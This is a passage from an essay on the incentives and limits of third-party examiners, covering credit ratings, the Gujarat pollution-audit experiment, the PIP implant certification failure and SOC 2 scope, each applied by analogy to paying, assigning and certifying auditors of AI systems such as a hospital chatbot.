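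Suppose a pool contains 1,000 equal mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and each default costs half the loan. The average loss is 5% of the pool. If the top layer is safe until losses reach 20%, more than 400 borrowers must default before it loses anything. If the borrowers default independently, this will practically never happen, and the top layer deserves an AAA rating. But suppose there is a 5% chance that house prices fall across the country and half the borrowers default. The pool would then lose 25%, so the top layer has a 5% chance of losing money, which is far too high for AAA.

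The rating therefore depended heavily on the agency's estimate of how likely many borrowers were to default together. Investment banks made the problem worse by pooling the securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and dividing these into layers again.

Moody's had said that an AAA security should survive the equivalent of the Great Depression. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities.

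These failures do not show how much of the ratings inflation came from the fees. An agency could have honestly underestimated the chance of a national fall in house prices, as many people did. But there were also signs of something worse than honest error. In 2008, SEC staff found that agencies had adjusted their models' results without recording why, so nobody could later check whether the adjustments were justified.

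### What happened when S&P began charging borrowers

The switch in the 1970s allows a better test because Moody's began charging issuers before S&P did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's was already charging issuers in 1971, and S&P started in July 1974.

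Before the switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This increase lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

The comparison cannot show which agency was right before 1974, and S&P may have been too strict. However, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Correcting excessive strictness would not obviously produce that pattern.

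Charging issuers may also have advantages. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* points out that a contract between an agency and an issuer should make it easier for the agency to get confidential information. An AI developer might likewise share more with an auditor it had hired. The net effect on the rating depends on whether the extra information improves it more than the conflict of interest distorts it.

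Having investors pay for ratings again would not remove the conflict of interest. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants gave a company a higher rating if an important client of the rating agency would profit from a rise in the company's value, and a lower one if the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's investors were sophisticated, presumably because they were more likely to notice it. A hospital that had already bought a chatbot might similarly hope that its auditor would approve the chatbot.

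### Congress adds liability

In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of financial reforms. The act made it easier for investors to get a fraud claim against a rating agency past the first stage of a lawsuit, by requiring them to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. It also gave the SEC more power to punish agencies and repealed Rule 436(g), so a company that wanted to put a rating in its registration statement now needed the agency's consent. If it agreed, the agency would face the same Section 11 liability as an auditor.

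American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* reported that the agencies refused, and that S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. Most companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the ratings out, but SEC rules required them in the documents for many asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans.

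Ford's lending arm was trying to sell $1.08 billion of securities backed by car loans, but the sale stalled the week the act became law. Marketplace (2010) described the whole $1.4 trillion market as "shut down, essentially", although it had already been slow because credit was scarce.

The SEC gave way almost at once. On 22 July, Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that companies could leave ratings out of these documents for six months. Ford then went ahead with its sale. In November the agencies were still refusing, and a second letter, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), extended the relief "pending further notice". The relief was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and others asked the SEC to end it.

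The agencies could hold out because the government needed their ratings more than the agencies needed to appear in the documents. They could still rate the securities and collect their fees without appearing there. The SEC also worried that without relief, companies could not register these securities, and investors would lose the legal protections of registration.

Auditors accept Section 11 liability, so the episode does not prove that examiners will always refuse it. A rating is a forecast, unlike an auditor's opinion on last year's accounts, so an agency could do careful work on an AAA bond and still have to defend itself in court if the bond defaulted.

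### Lower ratings that told investors less

Dimitrov and colleagues examined whether the rest of the act made corporate bond ratings more accurate. They compared ratings from 2006 until the act passed with those from July 2010 to May 2012.

| Measure | Change after the act |
|---|---|
| Odds that a bond had a speculative grade | 19% higher |
| Odds of a "false warning" | 84% higher |
| Average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% |
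| Average fall in the company's share price after a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% |

Investors reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that they learned less from them, but their reaction to upgrades did not change. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves. An agency risks a lawsuit if it gives a high rating to a company that then defaults, but it is unlikely to be sued for giving a low rating to a company that survives. If an agency downgrades companies partly to avoid lawsuits, investors can learn less about a company from a downgrade.

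The false-warning figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Dimitrov and colleagues counted any speculative-grade bond that did not default within a year as a false warning, but a bond with a 5% chance of default deserves a low grade and will usually survive the year. The smaller price reactions are more convincing evidence. The recession might explain some of the changes, although the results were similar after the researchers allowed for economic conditions.

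Other evidence is mixed. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of US states rose and became more stable after the act. But *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar unrated companies, apparently because they feared another downgrade.

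It is also unclear how much legal danger the agencies faced. Langenbucher notes that the easier standard for fraud claims had a limited effect in practice, and Bradshaw wants the law to go further and make agencies liable for ordinary negligence. The agencies could not have known in 2010 how the courts would apply the act, so they may have reacted to a threat that later proved small.

The European Union chose a narrower rule, under which an agency has, since 2013, been potentially liable for misconduct if it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This should give a careful agency less reason to issue needlessly low ratings, but it does little to deter ordinary carelessness. The EU also required companies to change agencies in certain cases, and told public institutions not to write rules that rely solely or mechanically on ratings. The last measure addresses the regulatory licence,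 which liability does not affect.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying examiners differently comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

Since 1996, the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. The written safeguards were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

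Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

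1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

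Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of the factories under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under both systems with the colleges' readings.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
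| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have invented readings that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

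Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. An examiner can therefore be honest with one client and dishonest with another if the incentives differ, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also partly reflected a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

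The dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator penalized factories. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit had little reason to pay to clean up, even if its auditor told the truth.

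Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because they had to make strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Why the four parts are hard to separate

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing each change separately would have needed many more factories. Some changes would probably have failed alone. If the central fund had paid the auditors but factories could still choose them, auditors known for leniency would still have won work. Without rechecks, auditors could have kept a higher fee without doing better audits.

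When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling during the first year. The timing suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that those audits might be checked too.

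The trial lasted only two years, and factories and auditors might eventually have learned to bribe the colleges. The reform also did nothing about factories that avoided audits. About 30% of the factories in the study filed no report in a typical year, some because they said the requirement did not apply to them.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's Environment Audit Rules (2025) require random assignment of auditors, but they leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause still refers to audits assigned by the company responsible for the project. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in the division of authority. If companies end up paying their assigned auditors directly, they could still offer them more for a more favourable report.

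### Paying and assigning AI auditors

AI evaluators currently depend on charitable funding and fees from developers. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding: insurers, a regulator-run fund, businesses that use AI for sensitive work, and a levy on the industry. They recommend more research before anyone settles on one, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment.

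Each part of that experiment has a possible counterpart for AI.

| Part | Possible form for AI | Who has proposed or adopted something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Developers pay into a fund, which pays the auditors | Brundage and colleagues list it as an option |
| Outside assignment | A public body chooses from a list of qualified auditors | The EU, for certain systems built by the developer of the underlying model |
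| Rechecks | A second team repeats a random sample of tests | Brundage and colleagues, as part of their "auditor of auditors" |
| Limits on dismissal | The auditor serves a fixed term and the developer cannot replace it | The experiment itself; Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent shopping for a favourable auditor |

The largest developers could afford a fund. If each of the six companies in the White House accord paid in $5 million a year, the fund could spend $4 million on each company's audit and have $6 million left for rechecks. Whoever ran the fund would need to set the fees in advance. New York's attorney general similarly made rating agencies charge upfront in 2008, because an agency that gets paid only if the client likes its rating has a reason to please the client.

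Assigning auditors to AI developers is harder. Gujarat's auditors all took the same standard measurements, so almost any of them could audit any factory. An auditor of a frontier developer has to learn how the company's systems work, and few teams are qualified. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know a client. A term of three to five years would make that effort worthwhile, and the developer could not end it early over an unfavourable report. A public body could still remove an auditor for poor work or a conflict of interest.

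Somebody also has to supervise whoever assigns the auditors. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed might choose lenient auditors, and an insurer might choose strict ones to justify higher premiums. Drawing at random from a list of qualified auditors limits this power, but who gets onto the list still matters.

An AI auditor would still depend on the developer for access even if someone else paid the fee. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings because they need good relations with developers to see future models. Gujarat's auditors could measure a factory's smoke and wastewater with their own equipment, but an AI auditor may need confidential records and large amounts of computing power that only the developer can provide. A pooled fee would need to come with a legal or contractual right to that access.

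Rechecks work better for tests that another team can repeat than for judgements about a company's safety culture. Paying auditors to agree with a second team on such judgements could even encourage each team to write what it expects the other to write.

Some evidence supports giving the second check to people with no interest in winning business. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency in which the team that monitored existing CDO ratings made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

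Penalties for AI auditors should also cover false alarms as well as missed dangers. If an auditor could lose its licence for missing a danger but faced no penalty for inventing one, it might attach warnings to every model, much as the rating agencies may have downgraded too readily. Developers and customers would then learn to ignore the warnings. Rechecks can catch both false alarms and false passes, whereas lawsuits are mostly brought after someone has been harmed.

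Hiring software would be a better place to start a randomised trial than frontier AI, which has too few developers for researchers to learn much. A city could assign and pay auditors for a random half of the employers that use hiring software, let the rest hire their own, and have a second team recheck a sample of audits from both groups. If enough employers took part, the city could also test pooled fees and random assignment separately.

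## Does a tested sample vouch for the product in use? Product safety testing

Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure the smoke and wastewater that each factory released. A laboratory that certifies kettles, by contrast, tests only a few, and its mark then goes on thousands it hasn't tested. Anyone who certifies an AI system faces a similar problem, since customers will use it long after the tests end.

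### From a written standard to a mark

The certification of a kettle typically has six stages:

1. A committee writes a safety standard. It might limit how hot the handle can get and require the kettle to switch off if it boils dry.
2. The manufacturer sends samples to a laboratory, which tests them against the standard.
3. The certifier reviews the factory, including the parts it uses and the checks it makes on each kettle before packing.
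4. The manufacturer signs a contract that lets it use the certifier's mark as long as it keeps making the kettle in the same way.
5. Inspectors visit the factory without warning. They compare kettles on the production line with the approved design and may take some away to test.
6. If the kettles no longer match, the certifier can demand corrections or withdraw the right to use the mark.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best-known American certifier, began by serving insurers. According to *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2013), a group of insurance companies supported UL in its early decades and used its ratings to design and price their policies. If UL had been too lenient, the insurers would have paid for the resulting fires. In 1935, UL broke away from the insurers, became a non-profit and began charging manufacturers.

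Rating agencies made a similar switch in the 1970s, and their ratings became more generous. Xu and colleagues think manufacturers never gained the same power over UL, perhaps because it had a near monopoly and manufacturers that disliked its verdict had few alternatives. Their explanation is a short historical aside in a theoretical paper, and UL now has many competitors. Its testing business, UL Solutions, has also had public shareholders since 2024.

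The American government supervises many of these certifiers through its programme of Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. Employers must use certified versions of many kinds of electrical equipment, and OSHA, the workplace safety agency, decides which private laboratories may certify that equipment. A laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers, inspect production at their factories and check that nobody misuses its mark. OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular standards. It publishes a list of the laboratories, and UL has a database of the products it certifies, so a buyer can look up both the kettle and its certifier.

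### Why a few samples can be enough

Test results from sample kettles apply to the kettle a shopper buys only if the kettles are alike and the factory has not changed how it makes them.

If 2% of a factory's kettles have a faulty switch, a laboratory that tests 12 chosen at random has about a 78% chance of getting no faulty ones. Sample tests are good at finding a dangerous design, which affects every kettle, but poor at finding occasional manufacturing faults. The factory has to catch those itself by checking each kettle. The manufacturer may also send its best kettles to the laboratory, but a certifier can avoid this problem by buying some from a shop.

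Even a perfect sample becomes irrelevant if the factory later starts using cheaper parts. If the factory makes 5,000 kettles every working day and an inspector visits every three months, a substandard part could end up in more than 300,000 kettles before the next visit. An inspector who announces visits in advance might never see it.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, made a change of this kind and hid it for more than seven years. It had hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and later renewed that approval three times. After EU law moved breast implants into a higher risk class, TÜV also examined PIP's design file and issued a certificate in March 2004, 19 days after PIP applied.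 The approved design used a silicone gel from the American company Nusil.

PIP had been using a cheaper, unapproved gel since October 2002. TÜV inspected its premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants worldwide, leaving an estimated 400,000 victims. More than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants had them removed. PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the discovery, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence.

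TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) says that the company "never tested the implants" and certified PIP's quality management system. It omits the design certificate, which did not involve testing implants from the production line either. TÜV may well have been right that an implant made according to the design file would be acceptable, but the women received a different product.

### The missing gel

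PIP deleted its purchases of the cheap gel from its database but did not falsify its records of Nusil gel purchases. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. That year PIP made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. If each one held 300 grams, PIP needed six tonnes of gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department on their visits from November 2004 onwards.

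TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because PIP bought many materials for many products and could have had gel in stock. That could explain a small shortfall, but to make all the 2004 implants from stock, PIP would have needed to start the year with about as much gel as it had used in the previous three years.

TÜV also argued that the implants themselves had given it no reason for suspicion. It said their rupture rate was around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, about average for silicone implants, and rose only at the end of 2009. If so, waiting for complaints would have been a poor way to discover the fraud.

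### Opposite results in Germany and France

A German patient claimed that TÜV should have visited PIP without warning and looked at its invoices and delivery notes. The German Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there are signs that a device may not comply, the notified body must do whatever is necessary to meet its obligations. Wery (2017), in *Dispositif médical non conforme*, points out that the manufacturer still bears the primary responsibility.

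The EU court also said that these duties exist to protect patients, but that national law determines whether patients can claim damages for a breach. Courts in the two countries then disagreed about whether TÜV was liable.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV must compensate distributors and patients |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV was not at fault |
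| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | TÜV is not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturns the 2015 decision |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV is liable, in a separate case |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV was at fault, but another court must reconsider the damages |

DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported that the German court rejected a pensioner's claim for €40,000. The court held that TÜV could rely on the documents PIP supplied and did not have to check the implants' contents itself. TÜV Rheinland says that more than 240 German decisions have gone in its favour and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims. The last German claim failed in 2023.

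The French courts treated the missing gel purchases as a warning that TÜV should have acted on. The Cour de cassation accepted that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. TÜV could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

French criminal courts had meanwhile recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. This is consistent with the civil rulings, since PIP could have deceived an auditor who was also careless. The French reasoning is persuasive for the period from November 2004, when TÜV's auditors were checking the department that held the records, but weaker for the two years before.

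After May 2023, the French courts also had yet to settle when TÜV's responsibility began. The court in Aix had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon. It sent other cases there too, including one in which a Paris court had limited TÜV's responsibility to the period from September 2006. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that Lyon's judgments could also be appealed.

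In February 2023, the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reported an order to compensate 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) reports that the Cour de cassation ruled twice more in 2024 that the certifier could be liable. A woman's chance of compensation has therefore depended on where she sued and when she got her implants, even though the same certifier had approved all the implants.

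### Should the certifier pay?

The PIP case illustrates the argument for making certifiers pay, because the bankrupt manufacturer could not compensate its victims. Langenbucher notes that even in Germany, a later ruling by the Federal Court of Justice left room for injured people to sue a notified body for a civil wrong, depending on the facts. A certifier can also be liable for negligence under American law. Under a widely cited rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law, someone who carelessly performs a safety service for another company can be liable to people who suffer physical harm because they relied on it, even if they have no contract with the certifier. A patient hurt by a certified device may therefore have a better claim than a lender who lost money because of a careless audit.

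Xu and colleagues are sceptical that such liability makes certification more accurate. In their model, companies must get certified to do business, and competing certifiers simply add the cost of damages to their fees. Penalties on the company that made the false claim work better because they discourage the deception itself. However, the model treats each certifier's ability to detect a false claim as fixed, so it leaves out the most useful effect liability might have had in the PIP case, which was to make TÜV look harder at the purchase records.

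The EU also changed the inspection rules without waiting for the courts to agree. Langenbucher cites a 2013 regulation on notified bodies and the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which made unannounced visits compulsory. Under the 2017 regulation, a notified body must visit at random at least once every five years and must not tell the manufacturer its plan for these visits. During the visit, it must test a sample of finished devices or of material from the production process.

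These rules would have guaranteed at least one surprise visit during PIP's fraud, but they give less protection against shorter frauds. If a notified body makes one visit at a random time in each five-year period, a manufacturer that cheats for two of the five years has a 60% chance of not being visited while it is cheating.

### Identical copies of a changing product

AI systems satisfy the first condition for sample testing better than kettles do, because a trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied exactly. A certifier can compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one number, and later use it to check whether a hospital is running the model it tested. Identical copies also share any faults, but a supplier can replace a faulty model everywhere within hours, whereas thousands of women needed surgery to remove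 their PIP implants.

Besides checking that the deployed model is the one tested, the certifier would also need to record the chatbot's system prompt (its standing instructions), filters, databases and tools, and whether the supplier runs a compressed version of the model when demand is high.

If the chatbot runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital cannot compute the fingerprint itself. The supplier could show the certifier one version and give patients another, much as PIP's staff hid the gel before an audit. The certifier could reduce this risk by running some tests through an ordinary customer's account without telling the supplier, as a product tester might buy a kettle from a shop. It could also inspect the servers without warning.

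### One chatbot over a year

AI systems are much less likely than kettles to meet the second condition, that the product stays the same. Suppose a certifier approves version 3.2 of the hospital appointment chatbot in March, after it leaks patient records in four of 1,000 attempts, under the standard's limit of five. The supplier then makes a series of changes.

| Month | What happens | What the certifier should do |
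|---|---|---|
| April | The same chatbot moves to new servers | Keep the certificate if the fingerprints match and a short test gives similar results |
| May | A new system prompt makes the chatbot friendlier | Keep it if the new version passes the leak test before release |
| June | The supplier compresses the model to save money | Keep it if the compressed version passes the leak test before release |
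| August | The chatbot gets access to prescription records | Void it |
| October | The supplier trains the model further on old conversations with patients | Void it |
| December | A stricter filter blocks a newly discovered trick | Allow the repair immediately and test it afterwards |
| January | A newer model replaces the old one | Void it |
| February | The chatbot stays the same, but someone publishes a trick that works 30 times in 1,000 | Suspend it until the supplier fixes the problem |

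A change should void the certificate if repeating the original tests would no longer be enough to show that the chatbot is safe. The friendlier prompt might make the chatbot too helpful to someone pretending to be a patient's husband, but the leak test can measure that. Compression might weaken the chatbot's defences, and the same test should show this.

Access to prescriptions creates a danger that the certifier never considered. The chatbot could previously reveal that someone had an appointment, but now it could reveal that they take HIV medication. Five leaks in 1,000 attempts might be far too many for information that sensitive. If the chatbot can also order repeat prescriptions, the certifier needs to test whether someone could trick it into ordering the wrong drug.

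Further training, known as fine-tuning, changes the model's numbers and can weaken its safeguards even if the new examples are harmless. The model might also memorise patients' details from the old conversations and repeat them to strangers. The original test could miss this because it checked for leaks from the hospital's database. Langenbucher notes that a business that substantially modifies an AI system may count as its manufacturer under EU product liability law, so if the hospital does the fine-tuning instead of the supplier, it could become liable for injuries the chatbot causes.

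The newer model needs its own certificate, even if it is better at most tasks, because none of the old results describe it. The December filter is different because it is an urgent repair, and patients would remain exposed while the certifier repeated its tests. Delaying every such repair would make certified products less safe.

In February, the chatbot itself has not changed and still passes the test in the standard, but attackers now know a better trick. The certifier should add the trick to its tests, or buyers will rely on a certificate that is now only weak evidence of the chatbot's safety.

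### Small changes that add up

Several harmless-looking changes can together make a chatbot unsafe. Suppose version 3.2 has a true leak rate of four in every 1,000 attempts, and four small updates each raise it by 0.5 in 1,000. The rate is then six in 1,000, which is above the limit. The supplier should therefore compare each new version with the one the certifier approved, not only with the version before it.

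A test of 1,000 attempts is also too small to detect such changes reliably. A chatbot with a true rate of six leaks in 1,000 would still pass about 45% of the time. If the supplier could run the test three times and report only the best result, it would have about an 83% chance of passing, so the certifier should require it to report every run. The certifier would need roughly 20,000 attempts on each version to distinguish reliably between rates of four and six in 1,000, which automated tests could make affordable.

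### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have already had to decide which changes to an AI product need a new approval. Since 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

For example, a company might sell software that detects bleeding in brain scans. The FDA asks for a plan that describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan might let the company retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. If an update found only 93%, the company could not release it under the plan. The company would also need a new approval before using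 the software to detect tumours.

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the original assessment covered, but the FDA's approach is more specific about what a plan should contain. A comparable plan for the hospital chatbot could cover new servers, small changes to the system prompt and compression. It might even cover fine-tuning if the supplier specified what data it would use and how it would remove patients' details. It should not cover giving the chatbot access to prescriptions or switching to a completely different model.

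Such plans save time because the manufacturer runs the tests itself. A certifier that accepts such a plan should still keep some test cases secret and recheck a sample of the results, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

Plans are harder to write for general-purpose models. The developer may not know what the next version can do until after training it, so a plan written beforehand could easily leave out the ability that most needs testing.

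## Does a certificate cover what its reader relies on? Security certifications

A certificate can mislead even if the product never changes, because readers may think it covers more than the attestor examined. This mistake is easy to make with security certifications, because customers want to know whether a supplier will keep their data safe, and none of the main schemes assesses that directly.

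### What each signature means

| Scheme | What it covers | Who signs | What the signature means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A system that serves customers | Accounting firm | The company described the system fairly, and its controls were suitable and (in a Type 2 report) worked |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation or part of one | Certifier | The organisation has a working system for managing security risks |
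| PCI DSS | Systems that handle payment card data | Approved assessor, or the company itself if it is small | The systems met the card industry's requirements |
| Common Criteria | A product, such as an operating system | Certification body, after a laboratory's evaluation | The product has the security features its maker listed |
| CMMC | An American defence contractor's systems | Company official, often with an outside assessor | The contractor meets the government's requirements |

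In SOC 2, a company describes its system and lists its controls, which are safeguards such as closing the account of anyone who leaves the company, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on both. In a Type 1 report, the firm judges the controls at a single point in time, as TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* explains, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* lists five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so a company that wants an opinion on its controls over processing accuracy has to add processing integrity.

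SOC 2 produces a report, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 produces a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* notes. An ISO certificate therefore gives its reader much less detail. A company chooses which offices and services its security management system covers, so a software company could hold a valid certificate that leaves out the office where its programmers work.

Common Criteria has seven standard levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Like the AALs, they grade how thorough the examination was, so a higher level does not mean a safer product. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed its users were not hostile. A company that connected it to the internet could not rely on that level as evidence that it would resist determined hackers.

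CMMC, which the American government began adding to defence contracts in November 2025, makes contractors legally responsible for their own statements of compliance. Outside assessors visit at most every three years, but a senior company official must affirm every year that the contractor still meets the requirements. If the official knows the affirmation is false, or recklessly ignores whether it is true, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses plus penalties.

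The government has already used the False Claims Act under older security rules. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the real score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. However, the Act protects government money, so a hospital could not use it to recover its own losses from a supplier's false certificate.

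### An accurate report that misleads

Suppose a payroll company also sells an expense-claims app that it bought from a competitor last year. It hires an accounting firm to write a Type 2 SOC 2 report on the payroll system. The auditor tests 60 controls over 12 months, finds a few accounts that the company closed late, and gives a clean opinion.

A retailer with 3,000 employees uses both products. Its purchasing team asks the payroll company for "your SOC 2", receives the report and marks the supplier as approved. Three months later, a hacker guesses the administrator's password for the expenses app and steals every employee's bank details.

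Every sentence in the report is still true. Its title names the payroll system, and the description defines where that system ends. The retailer wanted to know whether the company would protect its employees' data, but the auditor examined only one of the two places where the company kept that data.

The threat of a lawsuit would probably not have helped, because the auditor did careful work within the agreed scope. The payroll company chose that scope and had a reason to pick its better-run system. This is normal practice. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco-Best's written witness statement on the US Department of Labor's website, a SOC 2 examination generally covers one or more systems that provide services, and management can choose to leave out its subcontractors' work.

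A real report on an AI product has similar limits. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers a contract management service that includes Leah, an AI tool that reads contracts and picks out key dates and obligations. The company chose the security, availability and confidentiality categories and left out processing integrity, so a customer cannot learn from the opinion how often Leah gets a date wrong. The auditor did not examine Microsoft's Azure, which hosts the service, or the controls that customers themselves must have in place. ContractPod says it built Leah partly on OpenAI's technology, but the auditor's opinion does not mention OpenAI.

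The auditor stated on the first page of its report that it had not examined Azure or the customers' controls. It also restricted the report to readers who understand, among other things, internal control and its limitations. A purchasing assistant who only checks that the supplier has a SOC 2 report may not be one of those readers.

### Was any breached company compliant?

The payment card industry offers some evidence on whether security standards prevent breaches. Verizon, an American telecoms company, both assesses companies against PCI DSS and investigates thefts of card data. Its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) says that the company investigated nearly 300 breaches between 2010 and 2016, and that none of the victims fully complied with PCI DSS at the time.

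Chance cannot explain this result. The share of companies that passed Verizon's assessments rose from 11% in 2012 to 55% in 2016. Even if the share had stayed at 11%, we would expect about 33 of 300 victims to have been compliant if compliance had nothing to do with breaches.

The way investigators judge compliance could explain much of it, though. PCI DSS has 12 main requirements, divided into hundreds of smaller ones, and a company must meet all that apply to it. If a company has a 99% chance of meeting each of 240 requirements, and these chances are independent, it has only a 9% chance of meeting them all. An investigator who knows that a thief got in will search until they find out how. The cause will often be a missing update or a weak password, which breaks a requirement. A routine assessor who checked only a sample of computers might have missed the same fault and passed the company.

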